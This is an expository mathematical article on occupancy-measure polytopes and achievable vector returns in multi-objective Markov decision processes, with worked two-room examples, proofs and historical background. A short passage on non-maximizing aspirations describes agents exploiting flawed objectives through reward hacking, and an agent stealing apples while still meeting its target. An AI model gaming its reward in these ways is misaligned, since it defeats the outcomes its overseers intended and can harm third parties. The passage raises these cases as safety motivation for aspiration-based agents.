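# Occupancy-measure polytopes and achievable expected returns in multi-objective Markov decision processes

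## Markov decision processes, vector returns and convex sets

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment it only partly controls. Usually, the agent receives one numerical reward at each step and tries to maximize the expected total. Many decisions affect several quantities at once, however, and then the first question is which combinations of expected totals the agent can achieve.

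Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, give the example of a commuter who can take the train or cycle to work while a strike makes train delays likely. The commuter cares about the probability of reaching work within 40 time units and the expected travel time. No deterministic plan gives both a probability above 90% of arriving on time and an expected travel time under 27 units. The commuter can achieve both by choosing at random, before setting out, between "keep trying for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle". The achievable pairs therefore depend on the kinds of plan the agent may use, and some lie between the pairs that deterministic plans produce.

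### The model and a two-room example

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a starting distribution p₀ over the states, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment then draws the next state. The Markov assumption is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of earlier history.

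An environment with two rooms can illustrate most of what follows. The states are room 1 and room 2, and the actions are *stay* and *move*. The agent starts in room 1, and *move* always takes it to the other room. The environment is deterministic, so any randomness in the outcome comes from the agent's choices.

Because the process never ends, the sum of rewards can grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, which gives step t the weight γᵗ. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying them by 1−γ makes them add up to 1 and turns a discounted total into a weighted average over time. In the two-room example γ = 1/2, so the rescaled weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the agent tosses a fair coin after every step and stops at the first head, the probability that it stops right after step t is the rescaled weight of step t. The "discounted share of time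 in room 2" is therefore the probability that the agent is in room 2 at the step on which it stops.

### Kinds of policy

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents classes of policies from the widest to the narrowest. A history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen and done so far, and may randomize. A stationary randomized policy draws a new action at each step, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, one for each way of assigning an action to every state, so the two-room example has four.

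The policy "move twice, then stay forever" for the two rooms is not stationary. The agent is in room 1 at both step 0 and step 2, but it moves at step 0 and stays at step 2, so its action depends on the step number as well as the room.

The smaller policy classes have practical advantages. Grand-Clément points out that a history-dependent policy may require storing the whole past, and that a randomized policy chooses actions partly at random, which is awkward to explain to a doctor when the actions are medical treatments.

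An agent can also use an initial mixture, which means it picks one policy at random at the start and follows it to the end. Suppose the agent in the two rooms tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between "always stay" and "always move". In any single run, it either never moves or moves at every step. An agent that instead tosses a fair coin at every step will almost surely do some of each.

### Returns with several components

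Let k be the number of metrics, the quantities whose expected discounted totals are of interest. The reward r(s,a) is then a vector with k entries, one per metric. (Where the reward also depends on the next state, averaging over that state gives an r(s,a) with the same expected totals.) The expected return of a policy π is the vector

v(π) = (1−γ) · E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where E is the average over all runs that π can produce, each counted by its probability. Grand-Clément leaves out the factor 1−γ, as much of the literature does. This changes the scale and nothing else: with γ = 1/2, the returns without the factor are twice as large. The expected return depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, the expected discounted share of time on each state-action pair.

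For the two rooms k = 2. Metric 1 is the discounted share of time in room 2, and metric 2 is the discounted share of steps on which the agent moves. The reward vectors are:

| | stay | move |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Room 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Under "move twice, then stay forever", the agent is in room 2 only at step 1, which has weight 1/4. It moves at steps 0 and 1, which have weights 1/2 and 1/4, so the return is (1/4, 3/4).

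Both metrics lie between 0 and 1, but many pairs in the unit square are unachievable. The agent is always in room 1 at step 0, which carries half the total weight, so metric 1 cannot exceed 1/2. The agent must also move at least once to spend any time in room 2.

The expected return is an average, and the return of a single run can be far from it. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), a paper on planning with several objectives, treats the return of one run as a random vector and a policy's value as the expectation of that vector. For example, suppose a policy tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between "always stay" and "move twice, then stay for ever". Each run returns either (0, 0) or (1/4, 3/4) with equal probability, so the expected return is (1/8, 3/8), which no single run gives.

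### Why an agent might have a target instead of a maximum

Any two policies can be compared on a single metric, but with two metrics, one policy may score higher on the first and lower on the second. Ranking them then requires a rule for trading off the metrics. The standard rule is a scalarization function, which turns the return vector v into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum w·v, where the weight vector w has one entry per metric. With a weighted sum, the agent can replace each reward vector r(s,a) with w·r(s,a) and solve an ordinary problem with one reward.

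The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes three situations in which converting several objectives into one reward fails or is not worthwhile. The weights may be unknown at planning time, as when a transport authority must plan around a pollution price that changes daily. People may be unable to state the weights, for example when they have to value the loss of a beautiful view to a new railway line. Or the weights may be known but the function that combines the objectives may be nonlinear, in which case the combined rewards no longer add up over time.

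The last difficulty matters most for targets. Roijers and colleagues give an example with a function that scores a vector by its distance from the point (3, 3), where 0 is a perfect score. An agent collects (0, 3) on one step and (3, 0) on the next, without discounting, so its total is (3, 3) and scores 0. Applying the function to each step separately gives −1.515 per step, or −3.03 in total, even though the agent hit the point exactly. Including the history of past rewards in the state corrects the sum, but the number of states can then grow too large for the problem to be solved.

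Roijers and colleagues assume that more of each objective is better, and they find it hard to think of a scalarization function that breaks this rule "without employing a highly unnatural notion of reward". Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their metrics are relevant to the task, but a higher value need not be an improvement. For instance, one could describe their example task "Make a cup of tea" by the amount of water and its temperature, and nobody wants as much as possible of either.

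This disagreement is partly about words. A defender of the older view could say that the real reward was always closeness to the right amount of water, not the number of litres. But closeness is a nonlinear function of the total, so the problem with adding up rewards step by step remains. Roijers and colleagues also mention in a footnote that if the assumption is dropped and nothing replaces it, the planner can't rule out any policy in advance. Someone who only ever wants more can ignore most of the achievable returns and study the upper boundary, while someone with a target has to consider the whole set.

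A non-maximizing target is a return vector that the agent should achieve in expectation, or a convex set of acceptable vectors, which Dima and colleagues call an aspiration set. Their second illustration is a shopping trip. The agent is to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most one euro apiece. With o oranges, a apples and a cost of c euros, the aspiration set is

{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}.

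The agent fulfils it if its expected totals lie in the set. That is weaker than it may sound. An agent that comes home with twenty apples half the time and nothing otherwise, at one euro per apple, also satisfies the condition. (In this paper every run ends after finitely many steps and the totals carry no discount. The idea of a target is the same with discounting.)

Dima and colleagues give several reasons to prefer this to maximization. Many tasks are hard to express as one reward function, and people's preferences are hard to learn and to combine across everyone affected. An agent that maximizes a slightly wrong objective will also exploit the objective's errors. They cite reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through a flaw in the reward, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. The same concern motivates SatisfIA,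 a research project on non-maximizing agents led by Heitzig, one of the paper's authors. The project's premise is that maximization is unsafe whenever the objective function is not perfectly aligned with the outcomes people want. Another reason is that a planner that maximizes an overall objective may split a complicated job into subtasks, and "deliver this much by then" is a natural form for a subtask.

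A target does not make up for a poor choice of metrics. An agent that steals ten apples has the totals (0, 10, 0) and fulfils the shopping aspiration perfectly, although the target does remove any reason to steal a hundred. For further protection, Dima and colleagues rely on additional safety criteria, which their planning method applies when it chooses among the actions compatible with the target.

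### Convex sets and their parts

A target and the set of achievable returns are each a point or a region in k-dimensional space, and a few terms from convex geometry describe their shapes. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the weights on rewards over time sum to 1, an agent that always takes the same action has that action's reward as its return.

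A **convex combination** of points is a weighted average of them, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1. The convex combinations of two points fill the straight segment between them. For example, (1.5, 1.5) is halfway between (3, 0) and (0, 3). It is the agent's expected return if it tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between always taking the first action and always taking the second. This is better on both metrics than the third action, which gives (1, 1). A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, as a filled disk does but a crescent does not. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations.

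A **polytope** is the convex hull of finitely many points. Equivalently, it is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. The filled triangle spanned by the three points above is a polytope, but the disk is not, because the convex hull of finitely many points has no round edge.

A **face** of a polytope is the set of points at which some linear function w·v is largest. In the plane, if a ruler at right angles to w slides across the triangle in the direction of w, the face is the part of the triangle it touches last. For w = (1, 1), the face is the side from (3, 0) to (0, 3), where the two metrics sum to 3. For w = (1, 0), it is the corner (3, 0). Weights may also be negative. For w = (−1, −1), the face is the corner (1, 1), which does not maximize w·v for any positive weights. If w is zero, every point ties, so the triangle is a face of itself. All its other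 faces are called proper faces.

A **vertex** is a face consisting of a single point, and an edge is a face of dimension 1. The triangle has three of each. Main and Randour use the notion of an extreme point, which also applies to round shapes. An extreme point of a set is a point of the set that is not a convex combination of other points in the set. The extreme points of a polytope are its vertices, and those of the disk are all the points on its rim.

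The **relative interior** of a polytope consists of the points that lie on none of its proper faces. For the triangle, these are the points strictly inside. The word "relative" matters for flat sets, such as the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that Main and Randour use as their example. This segment has no interior in the plane, because every disk around one of its points contains points off the segment. Its relative interior is the segment without its two endpoints.

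The shopping aspiration is flat in the same way. If the cost cannot be negative, the set is a rectangle in three-dimensional space, with corners (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0), (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10). An expected purchase of four oranges and six apples for seven euros lies in its relative interior. The agent can swap a little of one fruit for the other, or pay slightly more or less, and still fulfil the aspiration, as long as the expected total stays at exactly ten fruits.

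## The linear equations that define the occupancy polytope

The occupancy measure reduces a policy to one number per state-action pair. Let qₜ(s,a) be the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s at step t and takes action a there. Then

x(s,a) = (1−γ) · [ q₀(s,a) + γ q₁(s,a) + γ² q₂(s,a) + … ].

For the two rooms, x has four entries, x₁ to x₄, in the order room 1 *stay*, room 1 *move*, room 2 *stay*, room 2 *move*. The uniformly random policy chooses *stay* or *move* with equal probability at every step. The agent is in room 1 at step 0, which carries weight 1/2, and is equally likely to be in either room at every later step. Its share of time is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4 in room 1 and 1/4 in room 2. Each share splits evenly between the two actions, so x = (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8).

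The occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of a system of linear equations, with one equation per state. Four non-negative numbers that sum to 1 need not satisfy these equations. For example, no policy has x = (0, 0, 1, 0), because the agent would have to start in room 2.

### The flow equations

Let m(s) be the sum of x(s,a) over all actions a, which is the discounted share of time in state s. An agent is in state s′ either because it started there or because it arrived there from the previous step. The start contributes (1−γ)p₀(s′). An arrival comes one step after the agent took some action a in some state s, and each step has γ times the weight of the step before it, so the pair (s,a) contributes γ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a). Adding these up gives the flow equation for s′:

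m(s′) = (1−γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

The agent takes some action whenever it is in s′, so m(s′) is also the total flow out of s′ through its actions. This outflow equals the starting mass at s′ plus the discounted inflow.

In the two rooms, the agent arrives in room 1 by staying there or by moving from room 2, and it arrives in room 2 by staying there or by moving from room 1. With γ = 1/2 the equations are

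x₁ + x₂ = 1/2 + 1/2 · (x₁ + x₄) for room 1, and

x₃ + x₄ = 1/2 · (x₂ + x₃) for room 2.

Doubling both sides and collecting terms gives x₁ + 2x₂ − x₄ = 1 and x₃ + 2x₄ = x₂. The uniformly random policy satisfies both, because 3/8 + 6/8 − 1/8 = 1 and 1/8 + 2/8 = 3/8.

The flow equations imply that the entries of x sum to 1, so no separate constraint is needed. The transition probabilities out of each state-action pair sum to 1, so adding the equations over all states gives M = (1−γ) + γM, where M is the sum of all entries, and therefore M = 1. Since x ≥ 0, every entry lies between 0 and 1, so the set of solutions is bounded and forms a polytope.

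The rewards do not appear in the flow equations, so the polytope depends only on the transition probabilities, the starting distribution and the discount factor. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) relies on this in its model of people who share an environment but have different reward functions. Each person ranks the points of the same polytope, and a policy's rank for that person is the fraction of the polytope's volume that they like less than the policy.

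In both that paper and *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021), the discounted sum starts at t = 1 with weight γᵗ. Multiplied by 1−γ, those weights total γ, so the entries would sum to γ, but the flow equations in both papers make them sum to 1. Starting the sum at t = 0 removes the mismatch.

### Every policy satisfies the equations

The argument for the flow equations has to cover history-dependent policies as well. At step 0 the probability of being in s′ is p₀(s′) under any policy. For later steps, the Markov assumption gives

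Σₐ qₜ₊₁(s′,a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) qₜ(s,a).

The history may influence the agent's action at step t, but qₜ already includes that influence. Multiplying the identity by (1−γ)γᵗ⁺¹ and summing over all t gives m(s′) minus the step-0 contribution, (1−γ)p₀(s′), on the left and the discounted inflow on the right. Moving the step-0 contribution to the right gives the flow equation.

A stronger result for policies with memory doesn't need discounting. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved that for any rule there is a memoryless rule with the same state-action probabilities at every step. A memoryless rule may depend only on the step number and the current state. At step t in state s, their memoryless rule takes action a with the original rule's conditional probability of taking a, given state s at step t. The two rules agree at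 step 0. If they agree at step t, the identity above gives them the same state probabilities at step t+1, and the construction then gives them the same action probabilities, so they agree at every step by induction.

Suppose the initial mixture chooses "always stay" or "always move" with equal probability. At even steps the agent is in room 1 under either policy, and it moves with probability 1/2. At odd steps an agent in room 1 must be following "always stay", and an agent in room 2 must be following "always move". The memoryless counterpart therefore tosses a new coin at every even step to decide whether to move, while at odd steps it stays if it is in room 1 and moves if it is in room 2. In a single run the counterpart may move twice and then stay twice, which the mixture never does. But the mixture and its counterpart give the four room-action pairs the same probabilities at each step,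 so they have the same occupancy measure.

### Every solution comes from a stationary policy

Now take any x ≥ 0 that satisfies the flow equations, without assuming that it came from a policy. Define a stationary randomized policy by

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / m(s), where m(s) = Σₐ x(s,a) > 0.

In a state with m(s) = 0, the division is impossible, and any action probabilities will do. Zahavy and colleagues make all actions equally likely in such states.

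It remains to show that π really has x as its occupancy measure. By construction x(s,a) = m(s)π(a|s) in every state, including states with m(s) = 0, where both sides are 0. Let P_π(s′|s) be the probability of going from s to s′ in one step under π. The flow equations become

m(s′) = (1−γ)p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ P_π(s′|s) m(s).

The actual shares of time under π, which may be called m*(s), satisfy the same equations, because every policy does. Subtracting the two versions removes the starting term, so the difference d = m − m* satisfies

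d(s′) = γ Σₛ P_π(s′|s) d(s).

If D is the sum of |d(s)| over all states, this implies D ≤ γD, since the transition probabilities out of each state sum to 1. Since γ < 1, D must be 0, so the shares of time agree in every state. The action probabilities agree by construction, so x is the occupancy measure of π.

Together, the two arguments show that the non-negative solutions of the flow equations are exactly the occupancy measures of all policies. These solutions form the polytope X, and every point in X is the occupancy measure of some stationary randomized policy.

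For example, "move twice, then stay forever" moves out of room 1 at step 0, moves out of room 2 at step 1, and stays in room 1 at all later steps. These have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so x = (1/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4). In room 1, *move* has 1/2 of the total weight of 3/4, so the recovered stationary policy moves there with probability 2/3. In room 2 it always moves. This policy has the same expected discounted totals as the original plan, although a run under it almost surely keeps changing rooms forever.

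Different policies can have the same occupancy measure. "Always stay" and "stay in room 1, move in room 2" both have x = (1, 0, 0, 0), because the agent never enters room 2 under either policy. Policies that differ in a room the agent does visit can also share an occupancy measure, as "move twice, then stay forever" and its stationary counterpart do.

### The solution set for the two rooms

Two equations in four unknowns leave two entries free. If these are x₃ and x₄, the others follow:

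x₂ = x₃ + 2x₄ and x₁ = 1 − 2x₃ − 3x₄.

The entries x₃ and x₄ must be non-negative, which makes x₂ non-negative too, and x₁ ≥ 0 requires 2x₃ + 3x₄ ≤ 1. Plotted with x₃ and x₄ as axes, X is therefore a filled triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/3). The full vectors (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) at these corners are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3), and each comes from a deterministic stationary policy.

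The uniformly random policy has x₃ = x₄ = 1/8 and lies strictly inside the triangle, since 2/8 + 3/8 is less than 1. The policy "move twice, then stay forever" has x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 1/4, so it lies on the side between (0, 0) and (0, 1/3). Its stationary counterpart lies at the same point and randomizes only in room 1.

### Why returns are linear in x and not in π

The expected return adds up each reward vector r(s,a) with the discounted probability that the agent collects it. That probability is x(s,a), so

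v(π) = Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) x(s,a) = Rx.

The reward matrix R has one row per metric and one column per state-action pair. For the two rooms, its rows are (0, 0, 1, 1) for the share of time in room 2 and (0, 1, 0, 1) for the share of steps with a move. Multiplying R by the occupancy measure of the uniformly random policy gives the return vector (1/4, 1/2). Because this multiplication is linear, a weighted average of two occupancy measures gives the average of their return vectors with the same weights.

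Averaging the action probabilities of two policies has no such effect. Changing what the agent does in one room changes how often it is in each room, and the two changes multiply. Let p be the probability of moving in room 1 and q the probability of moving in room 2. Solving the flow equations for these probabilities gives

x₃ + x₄ = p / (1 + p + q)

as the share of time in room 2. "Always stay" has p = q = 0 and a share of 0, while "always move" has p = q = 1 and a share of 1/3. The average of their action probabilities is the uniformly random policy, with p = q = 1/2 and a share of 1/4. But the average of their occupancy measures is (1/2, 1/3, 0, 1/6), where the share of time in room 2 is 1/6, exactly halfway between 0 and 1/3.

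Because of this linearity, maximizing a single reward is a linear program, meaning that a linear function is maximized subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the entries of x, and dividing the entries of the best x by m(s) gives a policy. Extra requirements on expected returns are also linear in x. For example, the requirement that the agent move on at most half of its discounted steps is the single inequality x₂ + x₄ ≤ 1/2, whereas in terms of p and q it involves fractions with products of the two.

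Zahavy and colleagues use the flow equations for goals that no fixed reward can express. In pure exploration, for instance, the agent tries to spread its time as evenly as possible over the state-action pairs by minimizing the sum of x(s,a) · log x(s,a). This function is convex, so minimizing it over the polytope is a convex optimization problem, and every local minimum is a global one.

### The dimension of X

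In general there are |S||A| unknowns and |S| flow equations. If the equations are independent, their solutions form an affine subspace of dimension |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A|−1).

The equations are always linearly independent when γ < 1. If we choose one action in each state and keep only the |S| unknowns for the chosen state-action pairs, their coefficients form a square matrix. This matrix sends a vector d to 0 exactly when d(s′) = γ Σₛ P_π(s′|s) d(s) for every s′, where π is the deterministic policy that takes the chosen actions. The proof above showed that only d = 0 satisfies this condition, so the matrix is invertible and the equations are independent.

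Requiring x ≥ 0 does not lower the dimension of the solution set if some solution has only positive entries, because small enough changes in any direction within the solution space keep all entries positive. Such a solution exists if γ > 0 and the agent can reach every state from the starting distribution. The uniformly random policy then visits every state with positive probability and takes every action there, so all the entries of its occupancy measure are positive, and X has dimension |S|(|A|−1). For the two rooms, the dimension is 2 · 1 = 2.

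If the agent cannot reach some states, only the reachable ones count. Suppose the house has a third room with an exit into room 1 and no entrance, and the agent still starts in room 1. The formula with |S| = 3 would give dimension 3, but the flow equation for room 3 is

x(3, stay) + x(3, move) = 1/2 · x(3, stay),

whose only non-negative solution is 0 for both entries. The dimension stays at 2. It rises to 3 as soon as the agent has any chance, however small, of starting in room 3. Where the number of available actions differs between states, the dimension is the sum, over the reachable states, of the number of actions minus 1.

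The entries of every point in X sum to 1, so X lies in a hyperplane and has zero volume in the full |S||A|-dimensional space. The volumes that Alamdari and colleagues use to rank policies therefore have to be measured within the affine subspace that the flow equations define.

### Finite horizons and long-run averages

The flow equations change a little for problems that end after a fixed number of steps and for those with no natural discount factor. With a finite horizon of T steps, each step t from 0 to T−1 has its own unknowns xₜ(s,a), the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at that step. With the average-reward criterion, x(s,a) is the long-run fraction of steps in which the agent is in s and takes a.

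| | Finite horizon | Average reward, single recurrent class |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Σₐ x₀(s,a) = p₀(s) | no condition |
| Flow into s′ | Σₐ xₜ₊₁(s′,a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′∣s,a) xₜ(s,a), for t = 0 to T−2 | Σₐ x(s′,a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′∣s,a) x(s,a) |
| Total | 1 at each step, which follows from the rows above | Σₛ,ₐ x(s,a) = 1, a separate condition |
| Recovered policy | πₜ(a∣s) = xₜ(s,a) / Σₐ xₜ(s,a) | π(a∣s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ x(s,a) |
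| Expected return | Σₜ,ₛ,ₐ r(s,a) xₜ(s,a) | Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) x(s,a) |

The finite-horizon flow equation is the step-by-step identity used in the discounted proof, and the recovered policy is the memoryless rule of Derman and Strauch. This policy may have to act differently in the same state at different steps. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a finite-horizon setting with several objectives, where transitions and rewards may also change from step to step.

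Using separate unknowns for each step raises the dimension of the polytope. In the two-room example with three steps, the agent can be in room 1 at step 0 and in either room at steps 1 and 2, which gives five reachable combinations of step and room. Each combination allows one free choice between two actions, so the dimension is 5 instead of 2. The policy "move twice, then stay" now has its own point in the polytope, which no stationary policy shares.

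The starting distribution does not appear in the average-reward column, because the first steps have zero weight in a long-run average. The constraints therefore need a separate equation to make the occupancies sum to 1. One of the flow equations is redundant, since together they add up to 0 = 0.

A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside, and in which it keeps returning to every state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, assume that every stationary policy has exactly one such class, a condition known as unichain. Under this assumption, they show that the solutions of the average-reward equations are the occupancy measures of all policies, including history-dependent ones. The choice of actions in states with m(s) = 0 then does not affect the long-run occupancy. Under the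 recovered policy, the agent never moves from a state with positive m(s) to one with m(s) = 0, so the single recurrent class must lie among the states with positive m(s), and the agent eventually reaches it from any starting state.

The long-run fractions may not exist when a policy depends on time. Suppose the agent spends 1 step in room 1, the next 10 in room 2, the next 100 in room 1, and so on. Its fraction of time in room 2 keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. Luo and Pappas therefore assign a policy every value that its fractions approach along some sequence of times.

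The unmodified two-room example does not satisfy the unichain condition, because each room is a recurrent class under "always stay". The measure (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) solves the average-reward equations, but its recovered policy is "always stay", which leaves the agent in room 1 forever. A small chance that either action has the opposite effect would make the condition hold. The condition can be difficult to check in larger problems. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, notes that this check is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast on all large instances.

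### From inventory control to constrained problems

These equations came from operations research, and the average-reward version was among the earliest. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne (1959) defined the unknowns x_ij as the joint probabilities of a state and a decision, with one index for each. In the final version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, Manne (1960) used an example from inventory control and pointed out that linear programming and dynamic programming are closely related. Dynamic programming computes the best return obtainable from each state by working back from the best returns of its successors.

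In the discounted case, a short calculation with the flow equations makes the relationship concrete. Let r(s,a) be a single reward, and let u(s) be any numbers, one per state, such that

u(s) ≥ (1−γ) r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) u(s′) for every s and a,

with the sum running over the next states s′. Multiplying each inequality by x(s,a), adding them all up and applying the flow equations gives Σ p₀(s)u(s) ≥ Σ r(s,a)x(s,a). Every such u therefore puts an upper bound on the return of every policy. In the two rooms, with the time in room 2 as the reward, u = 1/2 for room 1 and u = 1 for room 2 satisfy all four inequalities, which confirms that metric 1 cannot exceed 1/2. The lowest such bound equals the highest achievable return, and dynamic programming finds the u that attains it.

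In *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain* (Wolfe and Dantzig, 1959), the states are also stock levels, and an inventory policy determines the probabilities and costs of moving between them. The linear program minimizes the long-run expected cost subject to the average-reward equations, and the proof already uses the fact that one flow equation is redundant. Wolfe and Dantzig credit Manne, d'Epenoux and Oliver with the formulation for finitely many choices per state. They contributed an algorithm that also handles sets of transition probabilities given by linear inequalities. It splits the search for an improvement into one subproblem per state, so it never has to list all the choices.

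Kallenberg traces the discounted program to a paper that d'Epenoux published in French in 1960, which also dealt with production and stock under uncertainty. d'Epenoux's 1963 paper in English, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, combined linear and dynamic programming for the discounted case. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, published in the same journal issue as Manne's 1960 paper, proved that some optimal solution of Manne's program needs no randomization.

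Researchers then began to study the whole set of achievable frequencies, not just the best policy. Derman (1962) showed for several control problems that the optimal rules belong to a smaller class and that linear programs can find them. With extra constraints on the frequencies, however, there may be no stationary policy that can replace the best rule for a long-run average. Derman and Strauch give this as their reason for studying which frequencies each class of rules can produce. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, added that randomizing among rules at the start produces no new frequencies, because some single rule gives the process the same probabilities.

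Derman's 1970 book has a chapter on state-action frequencies and constrained problems, which Kallenberg regards as the starting point for work on Markov decision processes with constraints. The book did not satisfactorily treat the average-reward linear program for the case of several recurrent classes. Kallenberg and Arie Hordijk did so in 1979, using a larger program that Denardo and Fox had proposed in 1968. That program adds a second set of unknowns for the states the agent eventually leaves.

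*Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) extended the theory of discounted problems with constraints to countably many states and actions. Stationary policies still suffice in this setting, but the linear program has infinitely many unknowns, so the paper also develops finite approximations. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers the finite theory for both criteria, with occupancy measures as the unknowns of its linear programs.

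## Why the vertices are deterministic policies

In the two-room example, each corner of the triangle X is the occupancy measure of a deterministic stationary policy. In every finite discounted process, the vertices of X are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies. One direction of the proof works by counting equations, and the other by constructing a reward for each deterministic policy.

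### Counting the positive entries

X consists of the non-negative solutions of |S| linear flow equations. Suppose a point x in X has more than |S| positive entries. These entries outnumber the equations, so we can change them in some nonzero direction d, keeping the other entries at zero, without violating any equation. For a small enough ε > 0, x + εd and x − εd have no negative entries, so both lie in X, and x is their midpoint. A vertex is the only maximizer over X of some linear function, but x can't be, because any linear function is at least as large at one of these two points as it is at x. A vertex therefore has at most |S| positive entries.

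Every state the agent visits must have at least one positive entry. If the agent visits all |S| states, each has exactly one, so the recovered policy x(s,a)/m(s) takes the corresponding action with probability 1.

A vertex uses exactly one action in each visited state even if the agent never visits some states. The flow equation for an unvisited state s′ is 0 = (1−γ)p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a), so no state-action pair with a positive entry contributes flow into s′. The positive entries therefore do not appear in this equation, and it can be left out of the count. This lowers the limit on positive entries from |S| to the number of visited states, which leaves no room for a second action in any of them.

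For the two rooms, at most two of the four entries can be positive, and there are six ways to choose two entries. Setting the other two to zero and solving the flow equations gives:

| Entries allowed to be non-zero | Solution | Point |
|---|---|---|
| room 1 *stay*, room 1 *move* | (1, 0, 0, 0) | A |
| room 1 *stay*, room 2 *stay* | (1, 0, 0, 0) | A |
| room 1 *stay*, room 2 *move* | (1, 0, 0, 0) | A |
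| room 1 *move*, room 2 *stay* | (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | B |
| room 1 *move*, room 2 *move* | (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3) | C |
| room 2 *stay*, room 2 *move* | (0, 0, 2, −1) | outside X |

The first row allows both actions in room 1 and none in room 2. An agent with no allowed action in room 2 must never enter it, so the equations force the occupancy of *move* in room 1 to be zero. The four middle rows correspond to the four deterministic policies.

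Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, use the same count for problems with a fixed number of steps. They treat each combination of a state and a step as a state, so the vertices correspond to all deterministic policies, including those that depend on the step number. They begin with processes in which every policy reaches every state at every step. For other processes, they change the transition probabilities slightly so that all are positive, apply the count, and let the changes shrink to zero.

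### A reward for each deterministic policy

For the converse, let the reward be 1 for the action a given deterministic stationary policy chooses in each state and 0 for every other action. The entries of an occupancy measure sum to 1, so the policy has an expected return of 1, the highest possible. Any point y in X that also reaches 1 must be zero on every state-action pair the policy doesn't choose. This leaves |S| unknowns, one per state, in |S| equations. Their matrix is invertible, as the calculation of the dimension of X showed, so the solution is unique. The policy's occupancy measure is therefore the only maximizer of this reward, which makes it a vertex.

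For B, which moves in room 1 and stays in room 2, the reward is x₂ + x₃. This is 0 at A, 1 at B and 2/3 at C. For "always move", the reward is x₂ + x₄, the share of steps with a move. This is 0 at A, 1/2 at B and 1 at C.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves the theorem without counting. By definition, a vertex is the only maximizer of some linear function, which can be read as a reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the occupancy measure of that policy must be the vertex. This argument is shorter, but it takes the existence of deterministic optimal policies as known. The counting argument also proves that they exist, because a linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at some vertex.

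The theorem applies only to stationary policies. If a deterministic plan depends on the step number, its occupancy measure can lie anywhere in X. For example, suppose the agent stays in room 1 at step 0, moves to room 2 at step 1, stays there at step 2, moves back at step 3, and then stays in room 1 forever. The plan's occupancy measure is (9/16, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16), which is strictly inside the triangle.

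### Duplicate policies and the number of vertices

The two-room example has four deterministic stationary policies but only three vertices, because "always stay" and "stay in room 1, move in room 2" both correspond to vertex A.

Two deterministic policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they visit the same states and take the same action in each of them. If they do, they produce the same runs. Conversely, if they share an occupancy measure, its only positive entry for each visited state is for the action that both take. A vertex therefore determines the action in the visited states but not in the others. The number of deterministic policies that correspond to a vertex is the product of the numbers of actions in the unvisited states.

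Three steps and two rooms make six combinations of step and room, so there are 2⁶ = 64 deterministic step-dependent policies. Because the environment is deterministic, each policy produces one of eight sequences of three actions, and the polytope has eight vertices. Each run passes through only three of the six combinations, and the actions chosen at the other three have no effect, so 2³ = 8 policies share each vertex. Mifrani and Noll give a formula for the number of policies equivalent to a given one: subtract one from the number of actions at each unreached combination, then multiply the results. Here that gives one equivalent policy instead of seven. The formula is correct when there is a single unreached combination, and their main results do not depend on it.

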